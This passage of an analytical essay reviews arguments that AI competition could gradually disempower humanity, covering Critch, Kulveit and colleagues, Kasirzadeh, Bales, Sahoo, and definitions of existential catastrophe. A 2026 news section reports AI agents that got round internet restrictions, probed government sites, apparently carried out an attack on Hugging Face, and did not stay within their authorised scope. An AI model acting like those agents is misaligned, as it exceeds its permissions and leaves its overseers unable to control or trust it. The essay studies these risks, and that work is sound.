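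Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He suggested that a company's board might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none can arrange it. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99% of what the board wanted, only about 37% is left at the end. Critch made the same point with a million steps, which leave almost nothing. This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is the point in dispute.

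Christiano thought that an AI which kept its board happy while drifting away from what the board wanted was a textbook case of misalignment, so his disagreement with Critch was partly about terminology. They also disagreed about the facts. Critch expected groups that cared only about power to outcompete the others and spread, even across rival countries. Christiano doubted this, arguing that people who care about human flourishing can invest too, and that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business.

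Christiano and Shulman's position holds only if engineers make AIs honest before companies and armies come to depend on them, and if the leaders who receive the warnings understand them and have enough power to act together. Critch's position holds only if each surrender of control looks small enough to accept even though the total is fatal, nobody can take control back later, and neglecting people brings a competitive advantage.

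Critch's position needs the fewest assumptions in the case of war. In his "flash war" scenario, two countries set their systems to retaliate massively against any attack, and a malfunction triggers a war that kills everyone. A commenter suggested that this could happen with AIs that were mostly aligned but bad at bargaining, if leaders trusted them because they did well at other tasks. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to get such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. The scenario requires only that leaders misjudge what an AI is good at, not that values drift gradually or that selfish firms have a permanent advantage.

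Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing societies would give up control step by step until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Both figures were personal estimates, not results of a model. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for an AI alignment newsletter, thought the gradual scenario would be implausible if people solved either alignment or coordination, and Critch agreed. In Shah's view, both problems contribute to the risk, since competition gives people a reason to use AIs before they are well aligned. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* also lists poor coordination among deployed AIs as a major source of existential risk.

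### Racing and braking in 2026

AI companies have since faced something like the choice that Critch gave his boards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

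This is close to what the two-laboratory example predicts. A company with a clear lead can stop without falling behind, while a company level with its rivals would give up ground without making the technology much safer. This also supports Critch's claim that competition changes what a company is willing to promise, even when people worried about AI risk founded it. A weaker promise does not necessarily mean dangerous conduct. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

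In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use in which they could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

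A leading company can therefore stop without a treaty, even when it loses something by stopping. This counts against any version of the race argument in which no competitor can ever slow down. But OpenAI was responding to visible, embarrassing failures that partly harmed the company itself. In the example, such failures make skipping tests worse for a company than running them. The production web has no such failures until late in the story, because customers are pleased with the companies.

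OpenAI's pause didn't stop its competitors. Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, October 2026) reported that Google restricted initial access. If rivals keep going, one company's pause may change who leads more than how fast the field advances. This is what Critch meant by a process that doesn't depend on particular agents.

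Some company leaders have tried to bargain, as Critch hoped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had held back one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

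The Hugging Face attack in July is relevant to the other side of the dispute, which relies on AIs to warn their owners. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Christiano and Shulman were describing much better aligned AIs, so the incident doesn't refute them. But it shows that companies were already giving agents considerable freedom before they could count on those agents to report what they were doing.

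## 2024 to 2026: The case that gradual loss of human influence is an existential risk

In Critch's production web, automated companies look after people only as long as the companies need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied the same reasoning to governments and culture. They argued that large institutions serve people mostly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence without a sudden jump in ability or any AI trying to seize power.

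Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
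4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

### What institutions need from people

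People have influence without trying, and it is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay because other people want her work. If AI did all the work, she would still want coffee, but businesses would supply it only if she had another way to pay.

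People may also lose work to machines that can't yet fully replace them. A student who expects software to read medical scans by the time she qualifies has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire and a stronger reason to buy the software.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a key reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A government has a reason to build schools if it depends on taxes, and to grant rights if it needs willing soldiers. A ruler also has to worry that troops will refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies over two generations.

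Their example of the opposite is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers need less from taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one, so this kind of income doesn't by itself end representative government. The comparison is a weaker guide to a state that could also do without human police, soldiers and clerks, because no such state has existed.

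Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread, some helping the people who hold them and others exploiting them. Until now, even a harmful belief has needed living believers, which limits the damage it can do. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century but have almost died out. If AI systems can produce, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology could survive the ruin of its human followers.

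Kulveit and colleagues' early example of a cultural pattern that spreads easily through machines is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. Sydney also spread because people found it interesting, so it isn't yet a case of culture evolving without people.

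### Why one institution might not correct another

People normally expect governments to restrain companies, and voters to restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also transmit harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes to smoking. In an economy that no longer needed human workers, businesses could likewise fund campaigns against laws that protected those workers.

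A remedy for one problem can also create another. Suppose a country taxes its AI companies and pays every citizen a pension. Before automation, citizens supplied most of the government's revenue, but afterwards they supply almost none. The pension solves the problem of poverty, but citizens now rely for most of their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, if they give the state power to protect culture from manipulative AI, it also gains power over what they read and hear.

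Countries that limit what AI may own or decide face the same problem as the countries in Bostrom's scenario that protect their hobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might end up in the states where people have the least influence, so they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They also cite a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, who argued that a seemingly beneficial technology can reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive.

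### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

The last step of the argument covers two outcomes. In one, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in the economy, with AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. A family that spends 15% of its income on food would have to spend 75% if its income doubled while food prices rose tenfold. If prices rose fifteenfold, the family could no longer afford its usual diet. If this happened everywhere and nobody intervened, people could die out, which would clearly be a drastic and permanent loss.

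In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but lose their say over what the economy does. Nearly all economic activity might go into building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to humans. Kulveit and colleagues call this "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life falls. The loss is drastic only if the machines' use of the resources has little value and people would otherwise have used those resources well. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume these two points rather than argue for them.

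Kulveit and colleagues argue, though not conclusively, that the loss of influence would be permanent. Institutions that weaken one another's ability to correct mistakes would make a reversal harder, and an AI police force that could predict protests would remove revolution as a last resort. These are reasons to expect a reversal to be difficult, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely one would be or how long people would have to attempt it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

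They also quote Critch, who by 2024 thought there was a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. The 50% estimate is well above his earlier one, but the increase is not independent evidence for the argument.

### Collapse through accumulated damage

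Institutions might also fail completely instead of running smoothly without people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

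This was partly a dispute about definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh argued that one could instead build up gradually, as with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

She illustrated it with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, which she called MISTER after its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts, and criminals can get into critical networks through household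 devices.

An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people don't trust their governments' instructions. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions they weren't built for. Governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Earlier damage could make the same blackout much more dangerous. Suppose that recovery requires fuel deliveries, payments, telephones, policing and reliable public information to work at the same time, and that each has an independent 95% chance of working. The chance of recovery is then 0.95^5, or about 77%. If years of trouble cut each figure to 70%, the chance of recovery falls to 0.7^5, or about 17%.

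The calculation does not show that the collapse would be permanent. If survivors could try again every year with the same 17% chance, the probability that they would fail twenty times in a row would be about 2.5%. For the loss to be existential, something would have to keep reducing the chance of recovery, or people would have to die out first.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answered that the modern world is far more interconnected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread worldwide, but a weaker reason to think nobody could rebuild afterwards, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic.

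Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* also call for different precautions. Extra AI systems that repair power lines and detect cyberattacks would make the blackout she describes less likely, but they would reduce the need for human engineers and officials, which could speed up citizens' loss of influence.

### Interacting crises in a multipolar world

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) asked whether catastrophe would still be plausible in a multipolar world where no single actor dominates in the coming decades, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI agents do not have insatiable goals. His paper is therefore a useful test of how much of the danger remains without a fast takeoff or a power-hungry AI.

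He argued that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact so that together they are much worse than the sum of each alone, and that the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. The harms he discussed included cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. To illustrate how costly cyberattacks can already be, he cited the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million.

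The harms interact mainly because some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the others. If unemployment and inequality cause unrest, governments have less capacity to stop cyberattacks. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people, who have the most power to act, may not notice how bad things have become because they have private doctors and gated homes. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

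Bales described three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. Societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue poor measures of what people want, and then be unable to take control back. Or AI systems could seize power more easily because people had already given them so much of it and were too disorganised to resist. In the first and last cases, the multipolar world he started with would end, so competition among many powers can lead to domination by one.

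He claimed only that this sequence was plausible enough to investigate. He compared his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without proving that it will. "Plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities. Giving each of the three claims a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, puts the risk at 12.5%, while giving each a 20% chance puts it at 0.8%.

Bales also deliberately left out interactions that reduce harm. He acknowledged, for example, that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. Leaving these out is reasonable for describing a bad scenario, but it means the paper can't show how likely the scenario is.

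### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences made this omission his main objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argued that they describe feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it. He thought they treated society as passive, even though technological change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

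Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička noted that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

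He also expected countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, so neither is likely to adopt AI the way the United States does. This counts against the claim that the loss of influence would be global, but competition could reduce these differences.

Jedlička proposed the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before any major technical breakthrough. A widespread fear that AI will make people powerless could therefore lead to laws that prevent that.

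The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's path to collapse includes temporary recoveries, and her story includes riots and wars, though they only make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues discussed regulation, redistribution and protest, and gave reasons why each might fail. But neither account shows that resistance would be too weak, which is a quantitative question.

For example, suppose each round of harm causes another round 1.2 times as large. After ten rounds, the harm is about six times its original size. If protests and new laws removed a tenth of the harm in every round, the multiplier would be 1.08, and the harm would still double in ten rounds. If they removed a quarter, the multiplier would be 0.9, and the harm would shrink to about a third. Resistance therefore only delays the outcome unless it is strong enough to bring the multiplier below 1.

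The effect of protest also depends on the order in which machines replace workers. If many people lose their jobs ten years before machines replace police and soldiers, they have ten years to protest while the government still needs human cooperation. If machines replace the police first, the government can ignore protests from the start. The history of the Luddites doesn't show which order is more likely, and Jedlička himself wrote that their direct impact was often short-lived.

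Jedlička also conceded that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He warned against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with machines cleverer than they are. If he is right, humans are less likely to lose power smoothly, but they could still lose it through violence.

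### Advisers, owners and voters

Some objections rely on AI itself to protect human influence. Christiano and Shulman replied to Critch that honest AI advisers would warn people in time, and the same reply can be applied to gradual disempowerment. People wouldn't have to do the work or understand every detail as long as the AIs acting for them did.

AI delegates could help citizens a great deal. A citizen's delegate might read every bill, explain which ones affect her and negotiate with the delegates of a million other citizens. Organising that many people is now slow and expensive, which is one reason small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such delegates among their possible remedies.

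They argue, however, that the drift can occur even if every AI does what its user asked. A company's AI raises its profits, a ministry's AI cuts its costs, and a citizen's AI gets her the best available pension, but none has the job of keeping the government dependent on its citizens. The citizen's AI might explain this to her perfectly, but its advice would help her less once the state no longer needed her taxes or labour, because she would have nothing to bargain with.

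Ownership and votes give people power that doesn't depend on their labour. But many people own little, so ownership does more to address the worry that all humans will lose control than the worry that most of them will. Voters could tax the owners or give everybody shares. They would have to do so while elections still determined who commanded the police and the army, and while people could still see that they were losing influence, even if the economy was booming.

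### How people use AI advisers now

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether today's AI assistants leave people in control of their own judgements. They used software that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's Claude models. They counted a person as disempowered in a situation if she had false beliefs about it, made value judgements that weren't truly hers, or acted against her values.

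One example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and get one that expresses a position she doesn't hold.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted this, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

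Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users left feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers did not attribute the rise to them, because the kinds of people who left feedback may also have changed.

The most important result for the hope of trustworthy advisers is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A preference model, which scores answers during training, also sometimes favoured the riskier answer, although its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Companies that train assistants on users' immediate approval may therefore produce advisers that make decisions for people instead of helping them decide. The ratings could also mean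 that some people want to defer to an assistant.

The study has important limits as evidence for gradual disempowerment. It mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or did next. It covered single conversations on one company's service. Two of the four authors were from Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

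It also measured something different from influence over society. A person can see her situation clearly and act on her values while having no effect on the economy or the government. Sharma and colleagues suggested a link between the two, though the study did not test it. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams win but their work no longer reflects what their human members value, economic and cultural life could drift away from those values even while people still take part.

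### A model of institutions that forget

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tried to quantify the decline of institutions. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect larger but less visible dangers. Sahoo expected that AI systems that compete for attention would worsen this tendency. Governments would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, delegate more decisions to AI to keep up, and gradually lose the skill to question those decisions. The AI systems would keep applying the values their designers gave them at the start.

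The model tracks an institution's capacity to challenge and change what AI recommends. In its main version,

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people don't use the capacity),

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI. If an institution delegates everything and its staff never exercise their own judgement, capacity falls by 17% a year. Half is gone in under four years, and about 3.5% remains after 18. Sahoo reported that institutions passed a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss it took 40 to 50 years, and with faster rates 8 to 12.

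Milder reforms, such as giving people a formal way to contest AI decisions, delayed this point but did not prevent it. Sahoo gave the delayed time as 25 to 35 years in the text and about 25 in a chart. Protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention delayed it to about 38 years.

Capacity can never rise in the equation, so even an institution that stopped all delegation and trained new staff could only keep the capacity it had left. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding, and varying the rates of loss affects only how soon the threshold is reached. Sahoo claimed that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but the equation would need another term to show this.

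The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo supported a loss of 10 to 15% a year by citing experiments in which people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15% a month of their accuracy in correcting it. A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. Skills that fade so quickly in an experiment may also return quickly with practice, but the model doesn't include this recovery.

As a historical check, Sahoo classified American federal spending as either prevention or crisis response. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. He also described this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because those percentages imply a total of about $175 billion and the federal government spends trillions. The decline fits his account, but a change in political priorities unrelated to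 lost expertise could also explain it. Sahoo acknowledged that one country's budget is not enough evidence, and that real institutions can change suddenly in ways his equations can't represent.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators that could show whether humans were gradually losing influence. For the economy, they suggested measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, they suggested measuring the share of popular content that people create. For politics, they suggested tracking the complexity of laws and the role of AI in writing them. They did not collect the figures or combine the indicators into an index.

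Some of the measures would be hard to interpret. A manager who approves 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Company records would show that a human made every decision, even if the manager never changed a recommendation. Sahoo suggested tracking how often officials challenge AI recommendations, but a drop in challenges could mean that the officials had given up or that the recommendations had improved. An auditor could tell the difference by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials caught.

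## 2013 to 2026: Whether a bad but populated future counts as an existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues call a future of rich but powerless people an enormous loss of human potential. Whether it would also be an existential catastrophe depends on how much value must be lost, and compared with what. Definitions that agree about human extinction can disagree about a future with billions of people.

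### Where the definitions draw the line

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
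- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Competition that erodes human values would normally lead to a flawed realisation, since the competitors would keep improving their technology. Bostrom used "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value comes about, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put things right. One of his examples is a civilisation of machines without consciousness, much like the world of the mindless outsourcers. He also allowed for a future full of minds that are far less happy than they could have been.

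Because the comparison is with what could have happened, a future can be better than the present and still qualify. If everyone on Earth came to live as comfortably as people in a prosperous city do now, and nothing ever improved after that, billions of people would be much better off. But this would be permanent stagnation, and anyone who thinks humanity could have spread to other planets and created far better lives should call it an existential catastrophe.

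Vold and Harris explain, however, that the worst risks on the severity scale in Bostrom's paper threaten "death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". If this means a reduction from today's level, a comfortable but stagnant world would not qualify.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, he distinguishes those that nobody living in them wants, those that only some want, and those that most want. A world in which competition has eliminated leisure and art could be one that nobody wants, because every competitor might prefer to stop. A world in which people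 are rich but have no influence might be one that most want, and contented people would have little reason to take back control.

Like Bostrom, Ord used "humanity" broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that he did not mean to exclude animals and that the word should cover any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, 2023) considered Bostrom's and Ord's definitions essentially equivalent and asked what "potential" means in them. If it means the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagined a worldwide dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best future remains possible, so potential in this sense is intact. But if life under the regime has almost no value, the expected value of the future (the average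 value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) has fallen by about 99%.

Greaves therefore thought that potential is best understood as expected value. On this view, an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, with the loss from everyone dying painlessly at once counted as 100%. She thought a threshold of 90% would do, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

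This definition draws the line between a disappointing future and a catastrophe in a different place from Bostrom's. Suppose people can expect the future to achieve 20% of the best possible value, and competition then cuts this to 15%. The future is now 85% short of the best, but because expectations were already low, it has lost only a quarter of its expected value, which is below either threshold.

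Gradual losses are harder to classify, because most of the definitions Greaves examined ask whether a particular event is a catastrophe. If competition removed 5% of the remaining expected value every decade, no single decade would come near the threshold. After two centuries, however, only

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

would be left. One definition she considered deals with this by comparing expected value at two dates, using the objective chances of each outcome, whatever anyone happens to know about them. On that definition, with a 50% threshold, an existential catastrophe would have occurred over the two centuries even though none occurred in any decade. She slightly preferred a definition based on the evidence available to the person judging, partly because it is unclear which theory should supply the objective chances.

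A definition based only on expected value doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagined a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, and life then returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, so anyone who wants to exclude such cases has to add permanence as a separate condition. If employers ran trillions of miserable digital workers for a century and then stopped, the suffering might exceed all the suffering in history, but under Bostrom's definition it would still count as something humanity survived.

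### Five multipolar futures

The table applies the tests of "drastic" and "permanent" to five ways a world of competing powers could end up.

| Outcome | Is the loss drastic? | Is it permanent? | Facts that matter | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are rich but have no influence | Only if machines put most resources to poor use | If people can never regain control | What the machines do with the resources | Does self-government matter in itself? Does value grow in step with resources? |
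| Most humans are destitute while machines flourish | Yes if only humans count, perhaps not if machines do | If the poor can never recover | Whether the machines are conscious and live well | Does machine welfare count? |
| Vast numbers of minds live at subsistence | Depends on how good their lives are | If nobody can ever limit copying | What the minds feel | Can many modest lives outweigh fewer excellent ones? |
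| The economy has no conscious beings | Yes, on most views | Unless machines later create conscious beings | Whether the machines really lack consciousness | Can anything have value without consciousness? |
| Groups with different values split the resources | Only if good uses get a very small share | If each group can keep its share | How large the shares are and whether they last | Does value grow in step with resources? |

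For the rich humans without influence, suppose people hold 1% of all resources and use them as well as possible, while machines hold the other 99%. If value is proportional to resources and the machines produce nothing of value, the future achieves 1% of what it could have, which is clearly a drastic loss. If the machines' use of resources is 60% as good as the best use, the future achieves

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 60%

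of its possible value. The loss of 40% falls short of even the lower threshold. The difference between these two verdicts comes from what the machines do, though people also have to judge how good it is.

The verdict can also depend on how much value extra resources add. Some people think that a few billion excellent lives would be almost as good as any future could be, so extra resources add less and less. One function with this shape is tanh(200r), where r is the share of resources that people use well. It rises quickly and levels off at 1. With a share of 1%, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96, so people would achieve about 96% of the possible value even if the machines wasted everything else. These figures exclude the value of governing ourselves, so someone who thinks that is a large part of a good life would count its loss as well.

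If most humans are destitute while machines flourish, whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on whose welfare counts. Greaves thought that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings are also intelligent and sentient. On this view, a future that treats billions of people terribly might still hold most of its possible value. The treatment would still be inexcusable, but the definition of existential catastrophe measures how good the future is overall, so it can leave out a grave injustice to people alive at the time.

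Some philosophers reject this way of adding up. On "person-affecting" views, what matters is how things go for particular people, so creating happy machines may not make up for impoverishing people who already exist. Greaves noted that it is unclear what such views imply about how bad extinction would be. She used extinction as the benchmark for her definitions and acknowledged that anyone who doesn't think it enormously bad would need a different benchmark. Such a person might still regard a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

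Whether a subsistence economy counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how many minds it supports as well as how good their lives are. Suppose the available resources could support either 10 trillion minds whose lives have a value of 1 each, or 1 trillion minds whose lives have a value of 50 each. The total value is 10 trillion in the subsistence world and 50 trillion in the other. The subsistence world therefore loses 80% of the possible value, which is a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss but not if it is 90%. Measured by average welfare instead, it achieves only 2% of the possible value. If the workers' lives are slightly worse than not existing, the total is negative, and adding more workers makes it worse. Hanson and Bostrom could therefore agree about the wages and population of this economy and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

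On nearly every view, an economy without conscious beings would be bad if it stayed that way. But Greaves pointed out that even AIs that feel nothing could later create large numbers of beings with good lives, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe. There is also no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, so a world without conscious beings would be hard to recognise in advance, and two people with the same values could reach opposite verdicts about the same robots.

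### How to value an action that changes a surviving future

The threshold matters a great deal to anyone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of putting the avoidance of existential catastrophe first. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people who care most about the long-term future should not follow this rule. MacAskill and Greaves had earlier argued that the long-term future should dominate our most important decisions, so the dispute is among people who share that priority.

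MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one, with a catastrophe counting as zero. If x is the action and b the baseline, its value has two parts:

existential impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b

trajectory impact = P_x × (K_x − K_b)

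An action has existential impact if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and trajectory impact if it makes the future better when no catastrophe happens. According to their precise version of Maxipok, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also near-best in existential impact. This would be true if trajectory impact were always relatively small.

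They illustrate the alternative with a case called Strong World Government. In it, advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. If governments unite into a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and exerts more authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%.

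If a future without the world government has a value of 1, expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With the world government it is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Dividing the change into its parts gives

existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

for a total of −0.04. Maxipok favours the world government, because a 5% loss isn't a catastrophe, but the world is better off on average without it. Uniting would be the better choice only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%.

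The result depends on the danger lasting only a century. If terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the probability of surviving six centuries would be 0.99^6, or about 94.1%. If nearly all of the future's value came after that, the world government's 95% would be slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi's example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but it doesn't show how often real choices resemble it.

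The same calculation can support a singleton. Suppose that without a world government, rivalry between states would gradually remove 20% of the future's value. Expected value is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, compared with 0.95 under the world government. Of the 0.158 gain, only 0.008 comes from preventing extinction. The other 0.15 comes from avoiding a gradual loss too small to be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2004 argument for a singleton could therefore succeed even if the losses from competition never reached his threshold for existential catastrophe, provided that the singleton did less damage than the competition.

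### Dichotomy

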